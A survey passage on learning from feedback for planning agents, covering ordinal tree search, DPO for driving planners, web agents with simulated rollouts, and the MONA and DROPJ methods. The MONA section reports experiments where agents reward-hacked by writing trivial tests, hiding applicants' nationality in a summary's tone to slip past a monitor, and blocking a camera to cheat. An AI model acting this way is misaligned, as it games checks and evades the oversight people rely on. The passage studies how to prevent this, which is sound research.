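In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, two of the same researchers, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), later criticised the method for needing a subtree of 2^n − 1 nodes, with 2^(n−1) rollouts, where ordinary tree search follows a path of n nodes. For a path of ten nodes, that is 1,023 nodes and 512 rollouts. The method also makes no use of transitivity, so even if A has beaten B and B has beaten C, it still has to compare A with C. With ten actions, it needs 45 comparisons to try every pair, whereas ordinary search gets a first estimate of each action from ten rollouts.

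Their remedy is to place every rollout on an ordered scale, such as lost, still playing or won, and store it. The search can then compare a new rollout with all the stored ones, so it can go back to one path per iteration. The Borda score replaces the average score in the UCT formula. An action's Borda score is the chance that a random result of that action beats a random result of another action, averaged over the other actions. In one of the paper's examples, action a has produced results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and action b has produced 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. Ordinary search ranks a higher because its average is 0.4 against 0.3 for b, while ordinal search ranks b higher because it wins two thirds of the pairings.

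Joppen and Fürnkranz compared six algorithms on seven video games, with budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 calls to the game's simulator per move. They tuned each algorithm separately for each game and budget, except for one specialised agent that had no settings to tune. Ordinal search had the best average rank, at 1.9, followed by ordinary search at 3.1 and preference-based search at 4.3. The doubling subtree did the most harm on small budgets. In the submarine game Jaws, with 250 calls, preference-based search won 37.5% of games, while the other two each won 85%. With 10,000 calls it won 80%, and in another game, Boulderchase, it won 82.5% compared with 62.5% for ordinal search. All the rankings came from the game's own score.

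Ordinal search takes less work partly because it uses feedback that places rollouts on a common scale, which a rater doesn't provide by saying only that one rollout is better than another. ReQueST's labels of good, neutral and unsafe would suit ordinal search, and the experimenters would no longer have to choose numbers for them.

Dropping the numbers also discards how much worse one result is than another. In the 2021 version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that a purely ordinal rule would accept a medical treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills 49%. They simulated 500 treatment decisions per run, with a choice between a treatment that cured 80% of patients and killed the rest and a milder one that slightly improved everyone's health. At the setting that gave the highest average wellbeing, the ordinal rule caused about 84 deaths per run, and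 a rule based on average scores caused about 80. A third rule compared death rates first, then compared wellbeing only among treatments whose death rates did not differ significantly. At its best setting, it caused between two and three deaths per run. They tested this rule on one-step decisions rather than in tree search. A warehouse planner that used only rankings would lose the same information, because a ranking can put contact with a person below a late delivery but can't record how much worse it is.

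### If a person answered every query

In all of these tree searches, a program made the comparisons. A person might take about three seconds per comparison, which is roughly the pace in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues if their 5,500 Atari queries took the full five hours. Finding the best of N candidates takes at least N − 1 comparisons.

| Search for one decision | Answers needed | Time |
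|---|---|---|
| Random shooting with 128 candidates, as in the apple-collecting agent of Rahtz and colleagues | 127 | 6 minutes |
| Cross-entropy method, 5 rounds of 200 candidates | at least 995 | 50 minutes |
| Preference-based tree search, 100 iterations, 5 nodes deep | up to 1,500 | 75 minutes |
| Ordinal tree search, 250 to 10,000 simulator calls, 5 per rollout | up to 50 to 2,000 ratings | 2.5 to 100 minutes |

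The sizes in the second and third rows are illustrative, but realistic planners are often larger. The warehouse robot also replans at every step, so even with random shooting, the eight steps of route B would take a rater about 50 minutes. A planner therefore needs a learned substitute for the rater inside the planning loop. In preference-based tree search, this could be a model that predicts the rater's choice and fills in the tables of wins.

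A person can still take part in real time if the agent shows only one rollout per decision. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) display where the agent will be over the next H steps if it keeps repeating its current action. The person either lets it continue or takes over for those H steps. The system treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the agent's and copies that preference to the next L predicted states, so one judgement gives several training examples for states the agent hasn't reached. This assumes that the same correction would be right in all of those states, which becomes less likely as L grows. Cai and colleagues tested the method on driving and robot-arm tasks, with simulated experts and real people, and report that it needed fewer demonstrations and less monitoring. However, the feedback trains a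 policy rather than guiding a search over alternatives.

### Tuning a trajectory generator on preferences

Driving research often uses preferences to shape the proposal distribution. Many driving systems have a trajectory generator, a model trained on recorded driving that produces possible paths for the next few seconds. One type, the diffusion planner, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by sensor data, until a path remains. Different noise leads to different paths, and a selector can then choose among them. Trajectory generators often work without a dynamics model that predicts how other road users would respond, so their candidates are not always full simulated rollouts.

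Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a generator on pairs of paths without a separate reward model. Write p for a path's probability under the generator being tuned, and p₀ for its probability under a frozen copy of the original. For a preferred path W and a rejected path L,

loss = −log[ 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(log(p(W)/p₀(W)) − log(p(L)/p₀(L))))) ]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β·log(p/p₀) in place of the reward, where β controls how far the generator may drift from the original. Suppose the original generator produces route A 50% of the time and route B 10%, and raters prefer B. With β at 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If tuning halves A's probability to 25% and doubles B's to 20%, the loss falls to 0.22, even though A is still more likely than B.

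A diffusion model doesn't give these probabilities directly. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) describe the usual substitute, which is to add noise to each path and measure how much better the tuned model predicts that noise than the frozen one does. They trained a real robot to fold clothes in a preferred style, using 60 demonstrations of that style and 60 of an unwanted one. They report that preference methods worked better than training on the preferred demonstrations alone.

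A label for a whole path gives little information about its parts. *RoDiF* (2026) deals with this by assuming that each step of the preferred trajectory is probably better than the matching step of the rejected one. In the warehouse, this assumption would count against every step of route A, although most are harmless.

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, tested DPO on a driving model at Waymo, using another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the rater. For each scene, the driving model produced 12 paths for the next five seconds. Gemini received camera images and a top-down drawing of each path, and picked the best one. Pairing its choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 preference pairs. The researchers used 2,037 scenes for training and 479 for evaluation. The evaluation score, from 0 to 10, depends on how closely the driving model's path matches three paths that people had rated.

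| Training | Score from human ratings | Average distance from the top-rated path |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 7.29 | 3.20 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated human path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human preference pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the path that people rated highest. Gemini's pairs raised the score further than human pairs did, but this doesn't show that Gemini is the better judge, because it supplied 11 pairs per scene and the human ratings supplied three. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, stresses that results depend heavily on how informative the chosen pairs are. The paths Gemini picked also scored only 1% higher than the original generator's most likely paths, and no car drove any of these paths.

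Reinforcement learning is another way to tune a generator. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used it in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to make a diffusion planner drive more aggressively, for example by overtaking a cyclist instead of following behind. They collected 4,489 clips of such driving, partly by looking for moments when a human driver had taken over from the automated system. The planner generated eight paths for each scene. Paths closer to what the human driver did received higher rewards, and training made paths with above-average rewards more likely. The human feedback therefore consisted of demonstrations rather than choices between paths.

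Five professional annotators then compared the planner's paths before and after tuning, without knowing which was which, on 199 clips where the original planner had departed most from the desired style. They judged the tuned version better or equal in 75% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes ties. If half the comparisons had been ties, the annotators would have preferred each version equally often in the rest.

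On the aggressive-driving test clips, tuning improved the typical candidate path but made the best one worse. The average distance between the planner's paths and the human driver's fell from 1.49 to 1.12, but the distance of the closest path rose from 0.77 to 0.88. A measure of diversity also fell, from 0.36 to 0.26. These changes matter if a selector is going to choose among the candidates, because its best option is worse and it has fewer real alternatives. Li and colleagues used selection on a public benchmark, where the planner generated 100 candidates and selected from those.

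*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pavement delivery robot whose scoring and generating components are trained separately. The scoring component ranks a fixed set of typical paths, and the generator adapts them to the scene. When an operator sees an unsafe or inconsiderate plan and takes over, the correction and the rejected plan form a preference pair. The scoring component learns to rank the correction's typical path above the rejected plan's. The generator learns to imitate the correction but not to avoid the rejected path, because that could damage acceptable paths nearby. The robot can therefore still generate something like the rejected path, but ranks it lower. The paper reports that tuning reduced its two measures of problems on real pavements by 40.0% and 52.1%. Some of the corrections came from a path-finding program in simulation, so these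 reductions can't be attributed to human judgement alone.

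## Does judging intermediate steps work for language models that plan in text?

A language model can write its plans in words, so a rater can read them without a decoder or a drawing. The text can contain both reasoning steps and predictions, but only the predictions are simulated rollouts in the strict sense. Suppose a language model directs the warehouse robot. It might write "the order is late, so take the short aisle", which is a reasoning step that the rater can see in full. It might also write "in the short aisle, the robot will pass within half a metre of the person packing boxes", which predicts the result of an action the robot has not taken and may turn out to be false.

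People have mostly judged reasoning steps. When language models predict outcomes, other language models or simple programs usually do the scoring. The evidence about human feedback on individual steps therefore comes largely from mathematics and applies to planning agents only by analogy.

### Language models as dynamics models

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, prompted a single language model in two ways, once to propose actions and once to act as a dynamics model that describes the state each action would lead to. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks in a given order, an action might be to pick up the orange block, and the predicted state is a description of where the blocks would then be. Their method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), searches the tree of possible actions with the UCT rule. The usual alternative, chain-of-thought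 prompting, has the model write its steps one after another, without describing the states in between or going back to try other steps.

No person judged these rollouts. Each step's score combined the action's probability under the language model with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state met.

| Method | 2-move puzzles (30) | 4-move puzzles (57) | 6-move puzzles (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
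| Chain of thought, LLaMA-33B | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, LLaMA-33B, 20 search iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With search, the weaker model clearly beat GPT-4 on the shorter puzzles and roughly matched it on the longest. Unlike GPT-4, it had help from the experimenters, who used the puzzle's rules to limit the search to legal moves, and from a score that compared each predicted state with the goal.

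Hao and colleagues also tested RAP on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Here an action is a sub-question, and the predicted state contains its answer. RAP solved 48.6% of the problems with ten iterations, compared with 46.8% when the same model wrote ten solutions and took the most common answer. This is only loosely a simulation, because nothing outside the text changes when the model answers a sub-question.

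Websites are a better test of prediction because a click can submit an order or change a privacy setting, and the agent may be unable to undo it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a web agent that predicts what each click would do before choosing one.

1. A language model looks at a screenshot of the page, proposes several actions, and discards the irrelevant ones.
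2. A dynamics model, either GPT-4o or a smaller model trained for the purpose, writes a short description of how the page would change after each action.
3. GPT-4o rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages several such ratings.
4. The agent executes the action with the highest average, looks at the new page, and starts again.

This is model predictive control in words. Gu and colleagues compared it with an agent that chose its actions without simulating them.

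| Benchmark | Tasks | Success without simulation | Success with WebDreamer and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, three self-hosted sites | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live sites | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live, live sites | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% |

The gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks. On VisualWebArena, a tree search that explored by actually clicking did slightly better, at 26.2%, but it took four to five times as long and had to reset the site whenever it backtracked, which is impossible on a live website.

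When GPT-4o rated the proposed actions directly, without the predictions, only a small part of the gain remained. This suggests that a judge does better with a predicted result to read than with the action alone, which is encouraging for feedback on rollouts. The judge was a language model, however, and people might not benefit in the same way. The ratings also covered only progress on the task, so an action that made the user's address public could still count as on track.

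Simulating two or three steps ahead worked less well than simulating one. The model tended to generate convenient next actions that the predicted page did not offer, so all candidate plans began to look plausible. A rater reading these longer rollouts would have had the same trouble telling the plans apart.

Later systems have kept the same basic design, which the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes as proposing candidates, simulating them and scoring the results. Much of the newer work tries to improve the predictions, since this kind of planning depends heavily on their realism (*WebSynthesis*, 2025). For example, WebEvolver improves the dynamics model and the agent together, and R-WoM looks up relevant knowledge before predicting (*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, 2026). *DynaWeb* (2026) instead trains a policy on simulated web pages, much as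 Dreamer 4 trained on simulated Minecraft.

The predictions have also stayed short and readable, so a person could judge them without special equipment. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a game-playing agent predicts both the next state and the reward in ordinary sentences. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a prompt that limits the prediction to the next web page and includes an explanation that an honest forecast of a bad page helps the agent reconsider.

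### Comparing step feedback with outcome feedback

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers counted both wrong final answers and correct ones that the model reached through at least one faulty step. In one such case, the model got the right number of face masks after writing that there are 2 days in a day.

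Human annotators labeled the steps. They saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. For outcome feedback, a program checked the final answer.

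In the tests below, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then selected one.

| Training of the model | How it selected a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
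| Imitation of human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone took far less human effort than training to imitate full solutions, and it produced nearly as many correct answers. But it left many more errors in the reasoning.

The last two rows differ only in the reward model, and training it on human step labels made little difference. The improvement from 4.4% to 3.5% could easily be noise. The 4.4% is an average over annotators, and would be 0.6% if both annotators had to find a mistake, or 8.3% if one was enough. The reward model trained on step labels also started from the parameters of the one trained on final answers, so it had learned from both kinds of feedback.

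Final answers were a surprisingly good substitute for step labels. The reward model trained only on final answers matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, an undesirable step may help. Brushing past a person gets the warehouse robot to the shelf in half as many steps, so a reward model trained only on whether deliveries were prompt would learn to score that step highly.

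Lightman and colleagues (2023) then collected a larger dataset of human step labels for mathematics, called PRM800K. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), step labels improved performance by about 8% over outcome labels, though collecting them took a lot of labour.

### Cheaper labels, and agents that use tools

Because human step labels are expensive, many later projects get them from other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces several of these sources for mathematics and gets its own labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Work on agents that use tools, such as search engines or a computer's mouse and keyboard, has added more sources. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) tests a version of a method called StepTool, which rewards an agent for following a reference run. *PRO-CUA* (2026) has a model grade each action that a computer-using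 agent proposes.

| Source of the step labels | Example | What a good label means |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Uesato and colleagues; PRM800K | A person found no mistake |
| Sampled continuations | Math-Shepherd; OmegaPRM | Attempts that continued from this step often succeeded |
| Formal proof checker | LeanPRM | The step is sound according to Lean |
| Reference run | StepTool | The agent chose the same tool as the reference run, or made progress towards it |
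| Another model | PRO-CUA | The model considers the action acceptable |

Only the human annotators give labels that record a person's judgement of the step itself.

Labelling steps is also harder for agents than for mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Yet an agent may learn too little from the outcome alone. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that an earlier project, ToolRL, found that rewarding only the final result did not give agents enough signal to improve their choice of tools. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for step-level reward models, is likewise based on the view that long tasks need feedback along the way.

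The best human evidence on tool use comes from *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which had people annotate the individual steps of tool-using agents and then tested how well 20 language models could judge such steps. The models tended to favour positive labels, which makes them a weak safeguard against bad steps, and they had trouble recognising neutral steps. Step scores still seem useful for choosing among attempts, because combining them with outcome feedback picked the best of several attempts better than outcome feedback alone.

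Errors by the judge matter more for a planning agent than for a policy in training. As *PRO-CUA* explains, training averages over many judgements, so an occasional mistake does little harm. But if an agent uses the same judge to choose its next action, one mistake can determine what it does. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, though, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step-level reward models can learn to exploit these errors.

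*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) studies whether a step-level reward model judges an agent's candidate actions better when it also receives a simulated rollout predicting the page each action would lead to. The paper argues that the dynamics models making these predictions should learn to bring out the differences between competing actions, instead of just reproducing the next page. Highlighting these differences would also help a human rater, who could miss a changed delivery address when comparing two otherwise identical descriptions of a checkout page.

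### Harvesting step preferences from a search tree

A search tree contains comparisons between steps. Sibling branches are identical up to the point where they split, so if the continuations of one succeed more often, either its step at the split was better or the difference is due to chance. The system can turn this difference into a preference pair without a human annotator.

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), a language model grows a search tree for each problem in a batch, writing the steps and helping to evaluate them. The system extracts preferences between steps, tunes the model on them with DPO, and then grows new trees with the tuned model. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) also applies preference optimisation to chains of reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026) deals with questions that require looking up documents, and uses a step-level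 reward model to guide the tree search that produces its preference pairs.

Suppose a language model is planning a delivery for the warehouse robot, and the tree contains two sibling steps, "cut through the packing area" and "go round by the loading dock". The system completes the plan eight times from each step. Six of the plans through the packing area deliver on time, and two of those by the loading dock do. The estimated values are 6/8 = 0.75 and 2/8 = 0.25, so the system records a preference for the packing area. DPO then makes that step more likely relative to the other.

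Eight continuations are a small sample. Even if both steps really succeeded half the time, a gap of four or more would appear in about 8% of such pairs. The system could allow for this by using a softer label of 0.75 in place of μ in the Bradley-Terry loss, because the packing area would win 75% of the time if the system drew one continuation of each step at random and split ties evenly.

These labels record only which step led to more on-time deliveries, so better statistics would not make them a measure of human approval. A rater might prefer the loading dock because the packing area is full of people, and running a hundred more continuations would only strengthen the evidence for the opposite label. The labels would reflect human preferences only if raters compared the sibling steps directly, or if the definition of success included what raters care about, for example by counting any contact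 with a person as a failure.

### MONA: approval in place of later reward

An agent rewarded for success may learn to succeed in ways that nobody notices. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy whose steps work only in combination. Their remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step without the rewards that come later.

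In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward for this step + rewards for all later steps

In MONA, it maximises

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without observing what the action led to. Any long-term planning the agent learns therefore has to make sense to the overseer in advance.

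Suppose a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests score 1.0 for quality, and the program passes 60% of them, which adds 0.6. Trivial tests score 0.95 for quality, and the program passes them all, which adds 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because their total is higher, at 1.95 against 1.6. MONA favours the thorough tests because it trains the test-writing step on the quality scores alone.

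Farquhar and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which first wrote tests and then a program to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA over ten random seeds. Both methods used the same feedback on each step, and differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected the first. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

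In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on that summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA agent didn't learn this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

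In the third experiment, the agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode after the first box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in, for nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without cheating.

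No human raters took part in these experiments. Language models supplied the feedback in the first two, and in the grid experiment the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. The results show that cutting off later rewards can prevent this kind of cheating, but they don't show how well people would judge a step's long-term value.

MONA agents also earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, almost by definition, and they will tend to miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, and see it as preparation for ones whose plans people can no longer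 evaluate. MONA also doesn't prevent single bad actions that earn a high reward, such as flattering a user.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a follow-up by an independent researcher (Heath, 2026), shows how much the results depend on the quality of the approval. It replaced the computed approval in the grid experiment with learned classifiers, which are closer to what a practical system would have.

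| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with computed approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data the original team released. The bottom row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent with so little training mostly fails at everything, including cheating, so the zero in the bottom row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath also attributes the result to insufficient training.

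### Should the overseer watch a simulated outcome?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that showing the overseer a simulated rollout of what the agent's action would lead to can bring back the problem MONA is meant to solve. They tested a similar idea in the loan experiment by basing approval of the summary on the decision a frozen model then made from it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the frozen model used this signal to make more profitable decisions.

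Ways of producing approval can be ranked by how much they depend on outcomes, with less dependence being safer. An overseer who predicts how useful an action will be, without watching what follows, is near the safe end. Simulating the agent's own continuation and judging the result is near the other end, because a perfect simulator would give the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator leaves some protection, since the agent gains nothing from exploiting features of the real world that the simulator omits.

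*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and shows overseers simulated outcomes so that they can catch flattery, which may look helpful until its consequences appear. The two positions are partly compatible because they address different failures. Seeing a simulated outcome helps a rater recognize that a single action is harmful, but rating that outcome also rewards any hidden sequence of steps that produces an attractive ending. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to deal with single bad actions in other ways.

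The loan experiment is a rather severe test of feedback on rollouts because approval depended only on the final decision. Raters in ReQueST label every transition, so they could object to a bad step even if the rollout ended well. They would notice a robot brushing past someone, but probably not a slight change of tone in a loan summary.

MONA limits how far ahead training optimises, but a planner still looks ahead each time it acts. A planner that adds up approval over a 20-step rollout can choose an early step because that step makes the overseer more likely to approve of the later ones. WebDreamer looks only one step ahead, so it comes closer to what MONA requires, provided that its score reflects an overseer's approval of the action and not just progress on the task.

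## What feedback data does this require?

Scoring rollouts by what people would approve of requires a record of their judgements. How people are asked limits what the planner can learn from their answers. The table applies five forms of question to the warehouse robot's route A, which brushes past a person, and route B, which stays clear of everyone.

| Form of judgement | Possible answer | What the agent can learn | What it can't learn |
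|---|---|---|---|
| Label for each state | The moment of contact is unsafe and every other step is neutral | Where the route goes wrong | How many good steps make up for an unsafe one |
| Reward sketch | A curve that falls as the robot nears the person | Where the route goes wrong, and how gradually | Whether another rater would use the same scale |
| Pairwise choice | B is better than A | How much contact matters compared with delay, given enough answers | Which part of A was bad, and whether B is acceptable |
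| Safe or unsafe | A is unsafe and B is safe | Whether a route is acceptable by itself | Which of two safe routes is better |
| Stated reason | B is better because A touches someone | Which feature decided the choice | How much that feature matters |

Labels and sketches require someone to decide what the numbers mean, as the experimenters did in ReQueST. Comparisons avoid this, but they don't determine the reward's zero point. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving the zero point can change which plan is best when plans differ in length.

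With the penalty of 6 for contact, routes A, B and C are worth 0, 2 and −1. If the learned reward is too high by 2 at every step, these values rise to 8, 18 and 9. A robot that wanders safely for 20 steps before delivering then gets 10 − 20 + 40 = 30, so the planner selects late delivery. The error cancels out if every rollout has the same number of steps, but not if a rollout ends at delivery. Knox and colleagues found that comparisons led to catastrophically poor behaviour in tasks of this kind unless they added a workaround. Another remedy is to use absolute labels, where raters mark an uneventful step as neutral and the designer sets neutral to a fixed value, which fixes the zero point of the reward.

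### DROPJ: driving inside the dynamics model

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared several of these forms in Car Racing, the game Reddy and colleagues used for ReQueST, but with real people answering. In their method, DROPJ ("dream-world reward learning from one-shot preferences and justifications"), a person creates the rollouts by driving, whereas ReQueST composes them with a search procedure.

1. The researchers played the ordinary game 600 times, for 1,000 steps each time. They mostly drove carefully but made some deliberate mistakes. A dynamics model learned from the recordings.
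2. A user drove inside the dynamics model with the arrow keys, watching its predictions on a screen. The user made ten drives of about 30 seconds each, some of them deliberately unsafe.
3. The system cut pairs of 20-step segments from these drives at random. The user said whether each segment was safe and, if both were, which was better.
4. A reward model learned from the answers, and the car then drove in the ordinary game by model predictive control. The planner simulated 15 action sequences of 15 steps each, executed the first four actions of the best one, and planned again.

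The answers set μ, the target in the Bradley-Terry loss:

| Left segment | Right segment | Which is better? | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | Left | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Right | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Equal | 0.5 |

The user can also skip a pair, for example when the dynamics model produces an incoherent picture. The "justification" in the method's name is the answer about safety, which raises an ordinary preference of 0.75 to a full preference of 1.

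The researchers compared DROPJ with ReQueST and with three simpler versions of DROPJ. The table shows how much human time each method needed to reach its best result.

| Method | Judgement | Time per answer | Answers | Time answering | Time creating rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Good, neutral or unsafe, for each step | 1.7 s | 3,675 | 102 min | 242 min of waiting |
| DROS | The same | 1.7 s | 2,205 | 61 min | 5 min of driving |
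| DROP | Choice, no ties | 7.1 s | 500 | 59 min | 5 min of driving |
| DROPe | Choice, ties allowed | 7.4 s | 500 | 62 min | 5 min of driving |
| DROPJ | Safe or unsafe, then choice | 7.9 s | 500 | 66 min | 5 min of driving |

The safety questions added less than a second per answer. The wait in ReQueST comes from its search, which took over three minutes to compose each 50-step segment. A faster computer would shorten the search, but harder tasks would need a longer one.

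The table does not include the 600 recordings. If each took as long as a drive inside the dynamics model, they required about five hours of play, several times the effort of answering questions. Most of the human time in Rahtz and colleagues' arena also went into teaching the agent how its environment works.

### What the different answers achieved

Each trained model drove in 10 trials on randomly generated tracks, and the main results came from one person's answers. The significance tests therefore account for variation between drives, but not between raters or repeated training runs.

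DROS and ReQueST used the same labels, so comparing them shows the effect of letting a person create the rollouts. DROS earned a higher return (the game's own score), though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). Both drove on the grass about equally often. The DROS segments were more varied, scoring 25.6 on a diversity measure against 14.4 for ReQueST. However, a person driving around may never find the states that the reward model overrates, whereas ReQueST searches for them. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest combining the two by adding a round or two of search after the user's drives.

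Comparisons worked considerably better than per-state labels. After 20 minutes of feedback, all three comparison-based methods had a higher return than DROS. Labelling every step of a 50-step segment took about 80 seconds, enough time for 11 comparisons. The labels were also partly guesswork, because the patches of road that determine whether a step is good were hard to see in the predicted images, so the user had to infer progress from clues such as the accelerator.

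The safety result is less clear. The per-state methods kept ReQueST's original reward values, in which the reward for new road is ten times the penalty for grass, so their planner gained little by avoiding grass. The game's score uses the same values, which makes the comparison of returns fair. But a heavier penalty might have kept DROS off the grass even with the same form of feedback.

Comparisons alone did not clearly make the car safer either. DROPJ drove on the grass significantly less often than both DROP (p = 0.004) and DROPe (p = 0.02), slowing down for turns that the others took too fast. But its return was significantly lower than that of DROPe (p = 0.006), though not of DROP. When a second person relabelled the DROPJ queries, the resulting car averaged a return of 2,086 and never touched the grass. Ordinary reinforcement learning, given the true reward, reached a return of about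 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

### Wrong answers and poor simulators

The researchers then corrupted some of the answers, first changing 60% of those in which both segments were safe. DROP and DROPe got much worse, while DROPJ lost some return but still stayed on the road. In DROPJ, such an error can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75.

Errors about safety did far more damage. When the researchers made answers wrong for queries with at least one unsafe segment, every method's performance fell sharply. DROPJ's rate of driving on grass worsened only slightly with up to 10% of these answers wrong, but worsened severely beyond 15%.

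The second labeller's answers give some idea of how many errors to expect. The two labellers went through the same 600 queries, and both skipped 172 of them.

| Type of query | Both answered and agreed | Both answered and disagreed | Only one answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unsafe segment (325) | 287 | 6 | 32 |
| Both segments safe (103) | 75 | 22 | 6 |

The two labellers disagreed on only 2% of the safety queries that both answered, but that excludes 32 queries that one of them found too unclear to judge. Counting those as disagreements raises the rate to 12%, not far below the level at which DROPJ broke down. Borderline cases are probably less harmful than the random errors in the test, because a car near the kerb is close to the line between safe and unsafe. The second labeller treated most such cases as safe, and the car trained on those answers drove near the edge slightly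 more often. In a preliminary test, several reward models trained on correct answers could flag obvious labelling mistakes for rechecking.

DROPJ performed surprisingly well with a poor dynamics model. When trained on 25 recordings instead of 600, the model could barely reproduce turns. The user then repeated the driving and labelling inside this model, and DROPJ's performance fell only slightly, while DROPe's fell more. With only 10 recordings, both methods could manage only trivial driving. DROPJ may have coped with 25 recordings partly because its planner looked only 15 steps ahead and checked the real road every four steps.

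The reward model had learned a shallow rule. The car still drove adequately when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both, probably because the reward model associated grey with safety and green with danger. Raters who see only grey roads and green grass can't correct this, because they would give the same answers whether they cared about colour or about the car leaving the road.

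### Do stated reasons put safety first?

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over performance. The proof concerns the strength of the training signal. As with the 88% of raters in the warehouse, a label of μ asks for a score gap of

gap = ln(μ / (1 − μ))

Fitting a label of 0.75 therefore requires a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite gap fits a label of 1, because the formula always gives a probability below 1.

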